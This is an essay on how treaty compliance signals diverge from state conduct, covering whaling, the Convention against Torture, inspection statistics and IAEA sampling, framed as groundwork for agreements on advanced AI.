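# Treaty Compliance on Paper and in Practice: How Signs of Compliance Diverge from State Conduct, and What This Means for Agreements on Advanced AI

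## Compliance, its outward signs, and following a norm

Treaty compliance is the match between what a state does and what an international agreement prescribes. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons, 2010) puts the number of treaties in effect at about 3,000 multilateral and 27,000 bilateral. No world authority enforces most of them, so governments judge one another by visible acts such as ratifying a treaty, passing a new law, filing an annual report or admitting an inspector. These acts are compliance signals, and a state can perform all of them without doing what the agreement prescribes. This problem has long existed in arms control, fishing and human rights, and any agreement on advanced AI would face it too.

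A footnote in *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) said that the parties to the international whaling convention had complied fully with its catch quotas. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) later reported new evidence that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data to look compliant.

### Compliance and its neighbours

The standard definition of compliance comes from the political scientist Oran Young, whose 1979 wording is the starting point for Simmons's *Compliance with International Agreements* (1998). Compliance occurs when "the actual behavior of a given subject conforms to prescribed behavior", and a violation occurs when behaviour departs significantly from the prescription. Because "significantly" appears only in the definition of a violation, small departures count as neither, and somebody has to decide how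 large a departure must be to count as a violation. Chayes and Chayes would decide this treaty by treaty. They think strict compliance is the wrong standard and ask for a level of overall compliance that is "acceptable" given the interests the treaty protects.

Implementation is the set of laws, agencies and procedures that a state adopts to carry out an agreement. It usually helps, but compliance can happen without it. Raustiala gives the example of the former Soviet Union, where economic collapse in the 1990s produced perfect compliance with many environmental treaties. Pollution fell with output, so governments did not have to act to comply. He expected the economies to recover, so he warned against judging compliance at a single point in time.

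Effectiveness is how far an agreement reduces the problem it was written to address. Chayes and Chayes used whaling to distinguish effectiveness from compliance. They thought the parties kept to the quotas and the whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high. The Soviet falsification complicates the example, since some whales were killed within the quotas and some outside them. But for most of the convention's history the quotas roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch, so even full compliance would not have saved the whales. Raustiala, who measures effectiveness one step earlier, by the change in behaviour that a rule induces, concludes that high compliance may even be a sign of low effectiveness. It can mean that the agreement had little depth, which is to say that it required little that states would not have done anyway.

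Norm-following is doing what a rule asks because it is the rule, even when nobody is watching and breaking it would be advantageous. Young called this motive "obligation", a sense of duty that does not depend on weighing gains and losses. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) shows that a state can comply without following a norm. As Raustiala points out, the treaty obliges many states to continue what they already do, which is to have no nuclear weapons. A country with no reactors, no money for a weapons programme and no enemy within range would comply fully. A country with the physicists, the plutonium and a hostile neighbour would comply just as fully if it abstained because it had promised to. Neither would have any warheads, but only the second would be following a norm.

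Chayes and Chayes think it is impossible to establish how much states comply overall. In their view, "states generally comply" and "states violate when it suits them" are rival working assumptions that no data could test. Simmons gives a more practical reason in her 1998 review: nobody knows what the denominator of a compliance rate would be. Scholars can compute a rate for "second-order" compliance, meaning obedience to a particular ruling by a court or panel. But governments that submit to a ruling are likely to be those already willing to make concessions, so scholars can infer little from that rate about other governments.

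### What each signal costs a state that intends to violate

An observer can learn from a signal when sending it costs a cheating state more than an honest one. In her 2010 review, Simmons distinguishes costs that states bear up front, which are supposed to screen out the insincere, from costs that arise only if a state violates the agreement, which are supposed to constrain it. A government that plans to cheat may still accept large up-front costs if joining brings aid, trade or the restraint of a rival. The argument that no rational government would accept such costs for an agreement it did not mean to keep therefore seems too strong, and the costs of each signal have to be assessed separately.

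Ratification requires a legislative majority in most countries, and sometimes a supermajority. But winning those votes is as hard for a sincere government as for an insincere one, and it is easy where the leader controls the legislature. A would-be violator also risks its reputation. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman calls a treaty "the complete pledge of a nation's reputational capital", but a state loses that capital only if others discover the violation. There is some evidence that the risk is real. In survey experiments by Michael Tomz, respondents were much more likely to oppose a policy when told that it broke international law. Simmons is cautious about this result because survey opinion does not translate easily into electoral pressure.

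Passing a domestic law takes parliamentary time and gives courts, prosecutors and opposition parties something to use against the government. Young observed that bureaucrats are deeply accustomed to following rules, so a government that legislates and then violates has to exempt some of its own officials or hide the programme from them. This burden is serious in states with independent courts but almost negligible in states without them.

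Periodic reports are the sign of compliance that takes the least effort to produce. *Information & International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala, 2010) describes self-reporting as often unreliable: it lets an honest state show its good intent, but its partners have to worry that others will not report accurately on themselves. A violator needs only a few people to write false figures and keep them consistent with the previous year's. It also takes a risk, because a false report, if discovered, is evidence of intent in a way that a missing report is not.

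When a state admits inspectors, the burden it bears begins to depend on what it is hiding. An honest state must escort the inspectors, accept delays and perhaps lose some commercial or military secrets. A violator bears the same burden and must also either risk discovery or pay to move the activity elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspects nuclear facilities under the NPT, an arrangement that Koremenos and Raustiala compare to a police patrol. The violator's burden drops sharply if inspectors may visit only sites that the state itself has declared.

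Visibly destroying equipment should set a cheating state back more than any other signal of compliance, because the state loses its means of violating the agreement, while an honest state loses only equipment it had no plan to use. This holds if the state cannot violate the agreement without that equipment. In June 2008 North Korea blew up the cooling tower of its Yongbyon reactor in front of foreign television crews. In November 2010 its officials showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a uranium enrichment plant at the same site. Enriched uranium offers a route to a bomb that does not need the reactor.

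### Four combinations of signal and conduct

If "signal" means formal acceptance of a rule, along with any reports or inspections that come with it, signal and conduct can combine in four ways.

| | Conduct matches the rule | Conduct does not match the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Signal given | Non-nuclear states in the NPT that admit inspectors and build no weapons | The Soviet Union in the whaling convention, reporting false catches |
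| Signal withheld | The United States on navigation under the law of the sea | Norway and Iceland, whaling openly after objecting to the moratorium (as of 2014) |

The United States has never ratified the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, but in March 1983 President Reagan announced that the country would act in accordance with the convention's balance of interests on traditional uses of the oceans, such as navigation and overflight. Cases like this complicate the many studies that estimate a treaty's effect by comparing states that have ratified it with states that have not. In her 2010 review, Simmons warns that this method can underestimate the effect, because states outside the treaty may absorb its norms and follow them.

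The American case shows that the absence of a signal is poor evidence of bad conduct, but it should not be taken to show much more. Reagan's announcement was itself a signal of sorts, although an easy one to make. American conduct also matched the convention only selectively from the start, because his administration rejected the rules on deep seabed mining. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Free navigation, by contrast, suits a country with a large navy.

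Norway and Iceland belong to the whaling convention, but its moratorium does not bind them because both objected to it (Payne, 2014, *Australia v. Japan*). They depart from the rule without violating it, and they mislead nobody. An open objection is a better guide to how many whales will die than a Soviet catch report. The difficult cases are in the top row of the table, where the two cells look alike until someone checks the conduct itself.

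### Keeping the letter and defeating the purpose

*Evading international law* (Búzás, 2017) describes a case between compliance and violation, which Búzás calls evasion. A state evades a law when it intentionally complies with the letter of the law but violates its purpose, to reduce an inconvenient obligation in an arguably legal way. He calls this a false positive because it looks like genuine compliance but can have the effect of a violation.

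Japan's "scientific" whaling is the best-documented candidate. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected in time, then withdrew its objection in 1986. The following season it began issuing permits under Article VIII of the convention, which lets a government authorise its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and to sell the meat. The first programme, JARPA, killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales over 18 years. Its successor, JARPA II, began in 2005, before the commission's Scientific Committee had finished reviewing JARPA. JARPA II set yearly targets of about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales.

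Australia sued in 2010. In the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the judges applied a test with two parts. They asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and implementation, in the use of lethal methods, were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. They answered yes to the first, broadly speaking, and no to the second. Much of the evidence came from Japan's own plans and catch figures:

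- The minke target was roughly double that of JARPA's last years, although the objectives of the two programmes overlapped considerably.
- The fin and humpback samples were too small, on Japan's own calculations, to give the information the research needed.
- Whalers took 853 minke whales in the first season, about 450 in each of several later ones and 103 in 2012–13. They took 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks. Japan never revised the targets, and maintained that it could get meaningful results from the much smaller catch.
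- After about 3,600 dead minke whales, Japan could point to two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which related to the programme's objectives.

The Court held by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside Article VIII and that Japan had therefore breached the moratorium, and it ordered Japan to revoke the permits. It also held, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its procedural duty to submit the research plan for scientific review. The documents Japan filed described fairly openly the programme that the Court later condemned. An observer who scored Japan on whether it filed its documents would have rated it fully compliant.

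The judgment fits Búzás's category of evasion a little awkwardly, because evasion is supposed to be at least arguably legal and the Court found that JARPA II was not. The programme had looked like evasion for more than eight years, and after the ruling it was a breach, though the whaling itself had not changed. The first programme never received such a ruling. Whether conduct counts as evasion or violation may depend on whether another state is willing to sue and on which judges hear the case. Judge Owada, one of the four dissenters, rejected the majority's understanding of the convention's basic character. He saw a divide between those who read the 1946 text in light of changed attitudes to whales and those who still read it as an agreement on managing a fishing resource. Japan left the convention in 2019 and has since hunted commercially in its own waters.

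Human rights law has the same gap. Búzás (2018), in *Is the Good News About Law Compliance Good News About Norm Compliance?*, argues that it arises because treaties turn social norms into law imperfectly, and governments under pressure from groups on both sides exploit what the text leaves out. He argues that France, in expelling Roma immigrants, and the Czech Republic, in segregating Roma children, violated the norm of racial equality and used technical compliance with the law as cover. His later book, *Evading International Norms*, recounts that many of the Czech Republic's Roma children ended up in schools for pupils with mild mental disabilities.

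### Why motive is hard to see, and what could reveal it

Evasion and norm-following both depend on intention, but the International Court of Justice declined to decide any part of the whaling case on that basis. It reasoned that states often pursue several goals with one policy, and that an objective test does not depend on what individual officials intend. It also saw no need to evaluate whether Japan's programme, JARPA II, had the attributes of commercial whaling, because the moratorium covered the programme either way. The Court heard expert witnesses from both sides during almost four years of litigation, but made no finding on why Japan hunted whales.

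A state's motives are even harder to establish outside a courtroom. A state has no single mind to inspect, and Young noted that governments often act in deliberately ambiguous ways. Duty, interest, fear of retaliation and incapacity can all produce the same conduct. Motives are also hard to establish when a state violates a treaty. Chayes and Chayes argue that states very often depart from a treaty without deliberately deciding to gain by breaking it.

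A state's motives for complying are easier to identify when different motives would lead to different conduct. The dominant theory among rationalist scholars, as Simmons (2010) describes it, is that treaties are self-enforcing. Each party keeps the agreement for as long as it gains more from continuing than from abandoning it, and is deterred from breaking it by the threat of retaliation and a damaged reputation, both of which require that somebody notices. On this theory, a state should stop complying when it would gain from breaking the rule and nobody can see. Scholars who think that states internalise norms would expect at least some states to keep complying. The two theories predict the same behaviour when a state is under observation or loses nothing by complying, so a long record of good conduct under those conditions is not evidence for one over the other.

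Few episodes show whether a state is following a norm. According to Chayes and Chayes, Robert Keohane surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient enough to put compliance in real doubt. If that count is roughly right, most American compliance required little sacrifice and provides almost no evidence about norm-following. Japan's commitment also became inconvenient in 1986, when the whaling moratorium began to bind. Research permits followed within a season, and the timing is suggestive but doesn't prove motive.

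To test whether a state follows a norm, researchers need a case where compliance required a sacrifice, the state's conduct was hidden, and they later learned about it from evidence the state did not expect to get out. A state that makes such a sacrifice in full view may be protecting its reputation, and a state that behaves well unobserved may have had no reason to cheat. The Soviet whaling records come close to meeting these conditions, and they count against norm-following. A government that resisted the same temptation would have left no falsified figures to discover, so even if norm-following is common, the evidence for it will be thinner than the evidence against it.

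## Why governments join and report without changing what they do

The Soviet Union falsified its whaling reports, but Chayes and Chayes argued in the early 1990s that such deliberate violations are exceptional. They assumed that states generally intend to keep the agreements they sign, and traced most lapses to vague treaties and weak governments. Political scientists call this the managerial account because it treats a lapse as a problem for the parties to solve together and relies little on punishment.

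### Lapses as problems to manage

Officials who helped write a rule have a personal stake in it. Chayes and Chayes cite the trade lawyer Robert Hudec on the early years of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Its meetings resembled a reunion of its drafters, who would have been embarrassed to break their own rules.

The managerial account gives three main causes for the lapses that do occur. Treaty language is often ambiguous, so two governments can read it differently in good faith. Some governments lack the money or staff to do what they promised. And many treaties call for social and economic changes that take years, so a state that is only late may look like a violator.

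The remedies are better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. Sanctions have little place because only powerful states can impose them, they work mainly against weak states, and retaliating for a minor breach can do more damage than the breach. On this view, transparency should deter even deliberate cheating, because a government that expects to be found out can expect to gain little.

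### What a high compliance rate can hide

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high and enforcement rare. They deny that this makes enforcement unnecessary, because states choose which treaties to write and may choose ones that are easy to comply with. They compare this to a school official who counts wrong notes at concerts and concludes that rehearsals are useless, because orchestras that have lost three quarters of their rehearsals play as accurately as the others. The official overlooks that those orchestras may have switched to easier music.

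A treaty's depth is how much it requires of states beyond what they would have done anyway. Nobody can observe what they would have done without the treaty, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation at signing or from the trend before then. They admit that both estimates are crude.

A hypothetical example shows why depth matters. Suppose that without a treaty, nineteen states would each release 90 tonnes of a pollutant a year and a twentieth would release 120. One possible treaty caps each state at 100 tonnes a year, and another at 60. Under either treaty, nineteen states stay within the cap and the twentieth ignores it.

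| | Cap of 100 tonnes | Cap of 60 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| States within the cap | 19 of 20 (95%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Total emissions without the treaty | 1,830 tonnes | 1,830 tonnes |
| Total emissions with the treaty | 1,830 tonnes | 1,260 tonnes |
| Reduction due to the treaty | none | 570 tonnes (31%) |

An observer who saw only the compliance rate could not tell these treaties apart. The less effective treaty can even have the higher rate. If only twelve states had kept to the 60-tonne cap, compliance would have been 60 percent, yet emissions would still have fallen by 360 tonnes.

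The treaties also differ in how much they tempt states to cheat. Under the 100-tonne cap, nineteen states would gain nothing by cheating, so their good record says nothing about whether they would resist a temptation. Under the 60-tonne cap, every state could save money by ignoring the rule while the others kept it. Downs and colleagues model this as a repeated game between two countries that have agreed to lower their tariffs. Let *g* be what a country gains in one period by cheating while its partner complies, *b* the benefit per period of mutual compliance over having no treaty, and δ the weight a country gives to the next period relative to the present one. If the partner responds to cheating by suspending the treaty for *T* periods, cheating does not pay as long as

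$$g \le b\,(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^T)$$

With δ set at 0.95, a two-period suspension deters a country whose gain from cheating, *g*, is up to about 1.85 times *b*, and a permanent suspension deters one whose gain is up to 19 times *b*. Deeper tariff cuts raise *g* faster than *b*, so they require longer suspensions. In the paper's example, both countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. A cut of 5 percent requires a two-period suspension, and 37.19 percent is the deepest cut that even a permanent suspension can sustain. These figures depend on the paper's choice of utility functions, but deeper commitments require longer suspensions wherever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.

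Their historical evidence supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. SALT II, the 1979 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, allowed the number of weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, commitments did become deeper, and enforcement grew with them. GATT members had used sanctions only once, whereas the World Trade Organization authorises retaliation unless all its members object. The Montreal Protocol became much deeper after 1987, with trade restrictions on non-members and a fund to help poorer members comply, so both schools can cite its later history as support.

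Downs and colleagues also dispute the managerial explanation of violations. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* were each about 20 percent larger than announced, which is hard to blame on vague wording. They also cite the battleship *Yamato*, but Japan laid it down in 1937, after leaving the treaty. Their GATT cases include European subsidies for wheat flour and pasta, which governments granted because farmers and manufacturers wanted them. Downs and colleagues suggest that political leaders prefer trade penalties low enough that they can break the rules when a domestic lobby presses hard. Such a government joins sincerely and wants the treaty to survive, but also wants room to break it occasionally.

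Oil pollution from tankers is the case that both schools most want to claim as support. From 1954 to 1978 the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but ships discharged from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. A new convention then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive. An official in port can check for a tank far more easily than for a discharge in mid-ocean, which supports the managerial emphasis on transparency. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because easier inspection and the threat of detention were introduced together, the case cannot show that either would have been enough alone.

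The enforcement account has a weakness too. A treaty's depth depends on what states would have done without it, which no one can observe, so a defender of the account can call any treaty shallow if states comply without enforcement. Downs and colleagues come close to this with the arms treaties signed as the Cold War ended, which required large cuts and had no enforcement provisions. They first count these treaties as deep, then doubt it because the Soviet system that would have kept the weapons was collapsing. The doubt is reasonable, but it leaves few cases that could prove them wrong. They also concede that new ideas, technologies and prices have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

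### Why governments that torture join a treaty against torture

Dictatorships that tortured were more likely to ratify the United Nations Convention against Torture, which came into force in 1987, than dictatorships that did not. Democracies roughly followed the opposite pattern, as expected if states mostly join agreements they already keep. Vreeland (2008) finds in *Political Institutions and Human Rights* that, by one measure of torture, no dictatorship without torture ratified between 1985 and 1996. Dictatorships with occasional torture ratified at a rate of 3.4 percent a year, and those with frequent torture at 5.8 percent.

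Explanations of why governments join treaties without changing what they do have turned to domestic politics and imitation, because the easy explanation, foreign rewards, is disputed. The Monkey Cage (2010), a political science blog, relayed the objection of Simmons and others that Western governments have no reason to reward such obvious insincerity and that there is no evidence that they do.

Vreeland argues that opposition parties explain why some dictatorships both torture more and join the Convention against Torture. If a dictatorship bans all opposition, people know that punishment is nearly certain, so few of them defy it and the police torture relatively few. In a dictatorship that permits several parties, some dissent is legal but nobody knows how much, and the police torture those who go too far. These parties also press the government for concessions, and joining the convention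 is one that requires little of the government. A dictator who rules by fear and has no legal parties to placate would rather avoid even a symbolic gesture against torture.

In Vreeland's data, 46 of 119 dictatorships signed. Of these, 29 had several legal parties, although such regimes made up only 43 percent of the observations. Dictatorships with several legal parties signed at 2.1 to 2.9 times the rate of the others, depending on the control variables. The effect on ratification loses statistical significance when Vreeland includes every control, which he attributes to missing data. The link between parties and torture could also partly reflect differences in reporting, since torture may come to light more easily where opposition is legal. He checked this by keeping only dictatorships that later legalised parties, whose earlier abuses might have surfaced by then. The link remained, though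 it was weaker in some tests.

In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) model a dictator who signs because he intends to violate the convention and wants his opponents to know it. The convention obliges its members to prosecute or extradite torturers found on their territory, so signing makes losing power more dangerous for a dictator who tortures. In the model, only a dictator determined to stay in power, by torture if necessary, will accept that risk. His opponents infer this determination from his signature and reduce their efforts to remove him.

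The model works only if the treaty has some force, because the opposition would learn nothing from a signature that carried no risk. It predicts that the worst torturers sign and that signing prolongs their rule. In the data, autocrats who went on to sign scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on common measures of torture than those who never did, and signatories stayed in power longer than comparable non-signatories. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012) describe the same pattern for human rights agreements more generally, which past violators are more likely to sign and ratify. The survival result is weaker support for the model than it seems, because leaders who will fight hardest to stay in power should last longer whether or not signing influences the opposition. It is also doubtful that people who live with a police force that tortures learn much about their ruler from the signing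 of a treaty at the United Nations.

In *World Society and the Nation-State* (1997), the sociologist John Meyer and his colleagues argue that governments make empty commitments because they copy a worldwide model of what a proper state looks like. They predict that if explorers found an unknown society on an island, it would soon have the usual ministries, official statistics and a seat at the United Nations. A government can adopt these features much faster than it can retrain its police, so a gap opens between policy and practice, which Meyer and his colleagues call decoupling. It can happen without strategic calculation or bad faith, and the gap should be widest in poor, weak states.

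| | Concession to parties (Vreeland) | Signal of resolve (Hollyer and Rosendorff) | Decoupling (Meyer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorships most likely to join | Those with several legal parties | Those readiest to torture to keep power | Those whose peers have joined |
| Cost of joining | Low | Serious if the ruler loses power | Barely considered |
| Opposition afterwards | Gives the regime some support | Gives up some of its resistance | No particular change |
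| Torture afterwards | Little change | May fall as resistance falls, or rise as the ruler clings to power | Little change, especially in weak states |

Hollyer and Rosendorff found suggestive evidence that opposition activity and torture both declined after governments signed. Opposition would also decline if governments had appeased the parties, so this finding does not distinguish their explanation from Vreeland's. A better test is whether torture still predicts joining among dictatorships with the same party system. Vreeland finds that it does not. Hollyer and Rosendorff reply that torture and legal parties are so closely correlated that his regressions cannot separate their effects, and that the effect of torture loses significance only when he adds many other controls. Seventeen of the 46 signatories had no legal opposition parties, and his theory does little to explain why they signed.

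The evidence for decoupling is also mixed. Hollyer and Rosendorff cite Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui, who found that by 2000 the average state had ratified 80 percent of the available human rights treaties, while monitors reported 35 percent of states as violators. In Vreeland's data, dictatorships ratified the torture convention far more readily when other states in their region had joined, as imitation would predict. But the number of members worldwide made no clear difference, and the regional pattern could also reflect similar political pressures on neighbouring states. Imitation also does not easily explain why 74 of the 129 authoritarian regimes that Hollyer and Rosendorff studied never signed.

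The three accounts can be compatible. In 1987, under both domestic and international pressure, Chile legalised opposition parties and signed the convention. What later happened to its ruler, Augusto Pinochet, became the best-known example used to argue that an insincere signature can still matter.

### When an empty promise binds later

General Augusto Pinochet ratified the Convention against Torture for Chile in 1988 and gave up the presidency in 1990. In October 1998 the British police arrested him in London at the request of a Spanish judge. Britain's highest court ruled that he had no immunity for torture committed after late 1988, by which time Chile, Spain and Britain had all ratified the convention. The British government sent him home in March 2000 on health grounds, and he died in 2006 without a conviction. Ratification led to his detention for more than sixteen months, but only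 after Chile had become a democracy, so the episode does not show that the convention protected anyone while he ruled.

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons argues that most governments ratify because they intend to comply. She calls those that ratify without intending to comply "false positives". Even an insincere ratification gives people inside the country ways to press for compliance. It can put a reform on the agenda of ministers and legislators who would otherwise have ignored it. Lawyers can cite the treaty in court, and opposition groups can organise around the government's public promise.

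She expects these mechanisms to work best in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. Citizens of stable democracies already have most of the rights in question, while those in stable dictatorships risk too much by demanding them. Hollyer and Rosendorff report that she found the torture convention reduced torture everywhere except in the most stable democracies and autocracies. Studies that compare members with non-members have their own problems, but researchers can at least use her theory to decide which countries to examine and how long to wait. Courts and movements need years to make use of a treaty, so conduct soon after ratification may reveal little about its effect.

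A government can take formal steps to implement a treaty without complying with it, as Egypt did. It joined the Convention against Torture in 1986 and later told the United Nations committee that monitors the treaty that the text was part of domestic law and police training. In the scores that Vreeland uses, torture in Egypt was "common" from 1988 to 1994 and "prevalent" in 1995. Egypt had several legal parties throughout this period, so the presence of opposition alone was not enough to stop torture.

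Powell and Staton (2009), in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, regard an effective domestic legal system as the main enforcer of human rights treaties. By their count, 83 percent of the convention's signatories violated some part of it in an average year, and 42 percent did so systematically. Because a single reported incident is enough to place a country in the first group, the 42 percent figure is a better measure of how often domestic mechanisms fail.

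### Who notices a violation and who complains

Courts, opposition groups and other states can act only on violations they know about. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, explains why some treaties have inspectors and others rely on governments' reports on their own conduct. The answer depends on whether the victims of a violation can tell that a state has harmed them and which state did it, and on whether their own government wants to protect them.

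Exporters notice when a foreign country blocks their goods, and their governments usually take their side and file complaints, so trade agreements need few inspectors. A state that secretly builds nuclear weapons threatens other states, which badly want to know but cannot easily find out. They therefore have reason to pay an international body to inspect, as the members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons do.

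Under a human rights treaty, the victims know what happened, but the government that should speak for them is the one that harmed them, so the information gets out through the victims themselves and private organisations. Many environmental agreements have neither victims who know what happened nor a government with a clear interest in speaking for them. People cannot feel the ozone layer thinning or easily trace the damage to one country, and governments that want to protect their citizens also want to protect their industries. Private organisations do most of the monitoring of these agreements too, but without victims to alert them.

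Even victims who know what happened may keep quiet. Dai points out that a torture victim who speaks up risks more torture, and a firm that documents a trade violation pays for evidence that also benefits its competitors. Governments can make silence more likely through the terms on which they join. Under the torture convention, the committee can hear complaints from other states only if the accused government has accepted Article 21, and from individuals only if it has accepted Article 22. By Vreeland's count, 38 dictatorships had ratified the convention by 1996, and only five accepted both articles. The others agreed to report on themselves but refused to let the committee hear people who could contradict them.

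Some reformers have proposed giving environmental agreements inspectors like those who visit nuclear plants. Dai warns against copying an arrangement without the incentives that sustain it. States pay for nuclear inspections because they fear that a rival will build a bomb. A government that protects its polluters has much less reason to pay for inspectors who would also visit its factories.

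## What an inspection can and cannot prove

When inspectors find nothing wrong at a site, how much they learn depends on how likely a violation seemed before they arrived and how likely they were to find one if there was one. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these two probabilities.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 20 of every 100 states violate an agreement, and that an inspection catches a violator 60 percent of the time and never accuses an honest state. Inspectors who visit all 100 states will catch 12 violators on average. The other 8 violators pass, along with the 80 honest states, so 8 of the 88 states with a clean result are violators. If *v* is the share of violators and *d* the detection probability, the chance that a state with a clean result is a violator is

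$$\frac{v(1-d)}{v(1-d)+(1-v)}=\frac{0.2\times0.4}{0.2\times0.4+0.8}=\frac{0.08}{0.88}\approx 9.1\%$$

The answer depends heavily on how likely cheating seemed before the inspection. A government that gives its rival a 60 percent chance of cheating will still put the chance at 37.5 percent after the same clean inspection. Two governments can therefore agree on what the inspectors found, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether to trust the inspected state.

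Now suppose that half of the violators work only at undeclared sites, and that inspectors visit only declared sites. Inspectors then cannot catch 10 of the 20 violators.

| Clean inspections in a row | Chance of violation, all violators within reach | Chance of violation, half only at undeclared sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 11.7% |
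| Without limit | 0% | 11.1% |

If inspectors could visit declared sites without limit, they would eventually catch all ten violators that use those sites. Ten violators would remain among the other 90 states, or 11.1 percent, and more visits to the same sites could not lower that figure.

The table also overstates the value of repeat visits, because it gives each one an independent 60 percent chance of success. A violator that hid a laboratory behind a false wall in March will probably still have the wall in September, so a second visit usually adds less than the first.

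A finding that a state has violated the treaty can also be wrong. If inspectors accuse 5 percent of the 80 honest states, they will accuse 4 honest states along with 12 violators, and one accusation in four will be wrong. If only 2 states in 100 violate, about four accusations in five will be wrong. Inspectors therefore need a way to check an accusation before anyone treats it as proof.

### Checking a sample

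At a large site inspectors rarely have time to measure everything. If a store holds *N* items, of which *r* are false, and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance that they pick at least one false item is

$$1-\frac{\binom{N-r}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no false item. With 5 false items among 100 and 20 checked, the fraction is about 32 percent, so the inspectors have about a 68 percent chance of finding at least one. With 10 false items the chance rises to 90 percent, and with only 1 it falls to 20 percent.

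A violator would therefore like to falsify as few items as possible, but it needs a certain amount of material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) builds its sampling plans on this. The agency first works out the smallest number of items, *D*, that a state would have to empty to get the amount it needs. It then chooses the acceptable chance of missing them all, β. Its safeguards glossary, which the IAEA (2022) publishes to explain its terms, gives a convenient approximation for the number of items to check:

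$$n=N\left(1-\beta^{1/D}\right)$$

For 100 items, five of them false, and a 5 percent chance of missing them all, this gives 46 items.

The violator can also take a little from many items. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each and a state wants 8 kg. It can empty four containers, and inspectors who check 20 will find an empty one about 60 percent of the time. Or it can take 4 percent from every container. Every container inspectors check will then be short, but only a measurement accurate to well within 4 percent will show it. For this reason the agency divides its sample between quick methods that can find empty containers and precise methods that can find small shortfalls.

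### When the state anticipates the inspector

The examples so far assumed a fixed share of violators. In practice, a government deciding whether to cheat will consider how often inspectors come, and inspectors will consider how often governments cheat. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) recounts how game theorists began to model this problem for arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the purpose of such models as finding the best inspection scheme, ideally one that induces legal behaviour.

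In a simple version, a state that complies gains and loses nothing. A violator gains *b* if it escapes detection and loses *f* if inspectors catch it. An inspection costs *c* and reveals an existing violation with probability *d*, and catching a violation averts a loss of *L*. If inspectors come with probability *p*, they catch a violator with probability *pd*, so it can expect

$$(1-pd)\,b-pd\,f$$

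A state can expect to gain from a violation if the inspection rate *p* is below the break-even point of *b*/(*d*(*b* + *f*)), and to lose if it is above. If states violate with probability *q*, an inspection visit averts an expected loss of *qdL*, which equals the cost of the visit when *q* = *c*/(*dL*).

With *b* = 1, *f* = 4, *d* = 0.5, *c* = 1 and *L* = 20, inspectors visit 40 percent of the time and states violate 10 percent of the time. Neither side can gain by departing from these rates. Every state would comply if inspectors visited more often, and the inspectors would then have reason to save money by visiting less. If they visited less often, every state would violate, and more inspections would be well worth making.

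| Change | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% |
| Penalty *f* rises from 4 to 9 | 20% | 10% |
| Detection probability *d* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Inspection cost *c* falls from 1 to 0.5 | 40% | 5% |

A heavier penalty halves the number of inspections but leaves the violation rate unchanged. The violation rate settles at the level where an inspection is just worth its cost to the inspectors, and the penalty doesn't change that level because inspectors neither pay nor receive it. With fewer inspections, they catch one violator in ten instead of one in five. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result well known in 1989 with the example of police and speeding drivers.

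The result assumes that inspectors relax as soon as a visit is no longer worth making. If they could commit in advance to an inspection rate of 41 percent, a state would lose on average by violating, so a calculating state would always comply. A heavier penalty would then be useful, because a lower inspection rate would be enough to deter violations. International inspectors are probably closer to this case than traffic police are. The agency plans its visits a year ahead under standing agreements, and it does not stop visiting a country because inspectors found nothing last time. Its members could, however, cut its budget after many years in which inspectors find nothing.

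The model also assumes that both sides know each other's gains and losses, and that the penalty is large enough to deter a state that is certain to be inspected. With these numbers, a state facing a penalty below 1 would violate even under constant inspection. Raising the penalty past that threshold would cut the violation rate from 100 percent to 10 percent. Some agreements may well be below the threshold, since states rarely punish treaty violations heavily.

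### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA does not know how much each government values having a bomb, and its glossary calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". The agency bases its targets on how much material a bomb needs and how long it takes to make one.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium.

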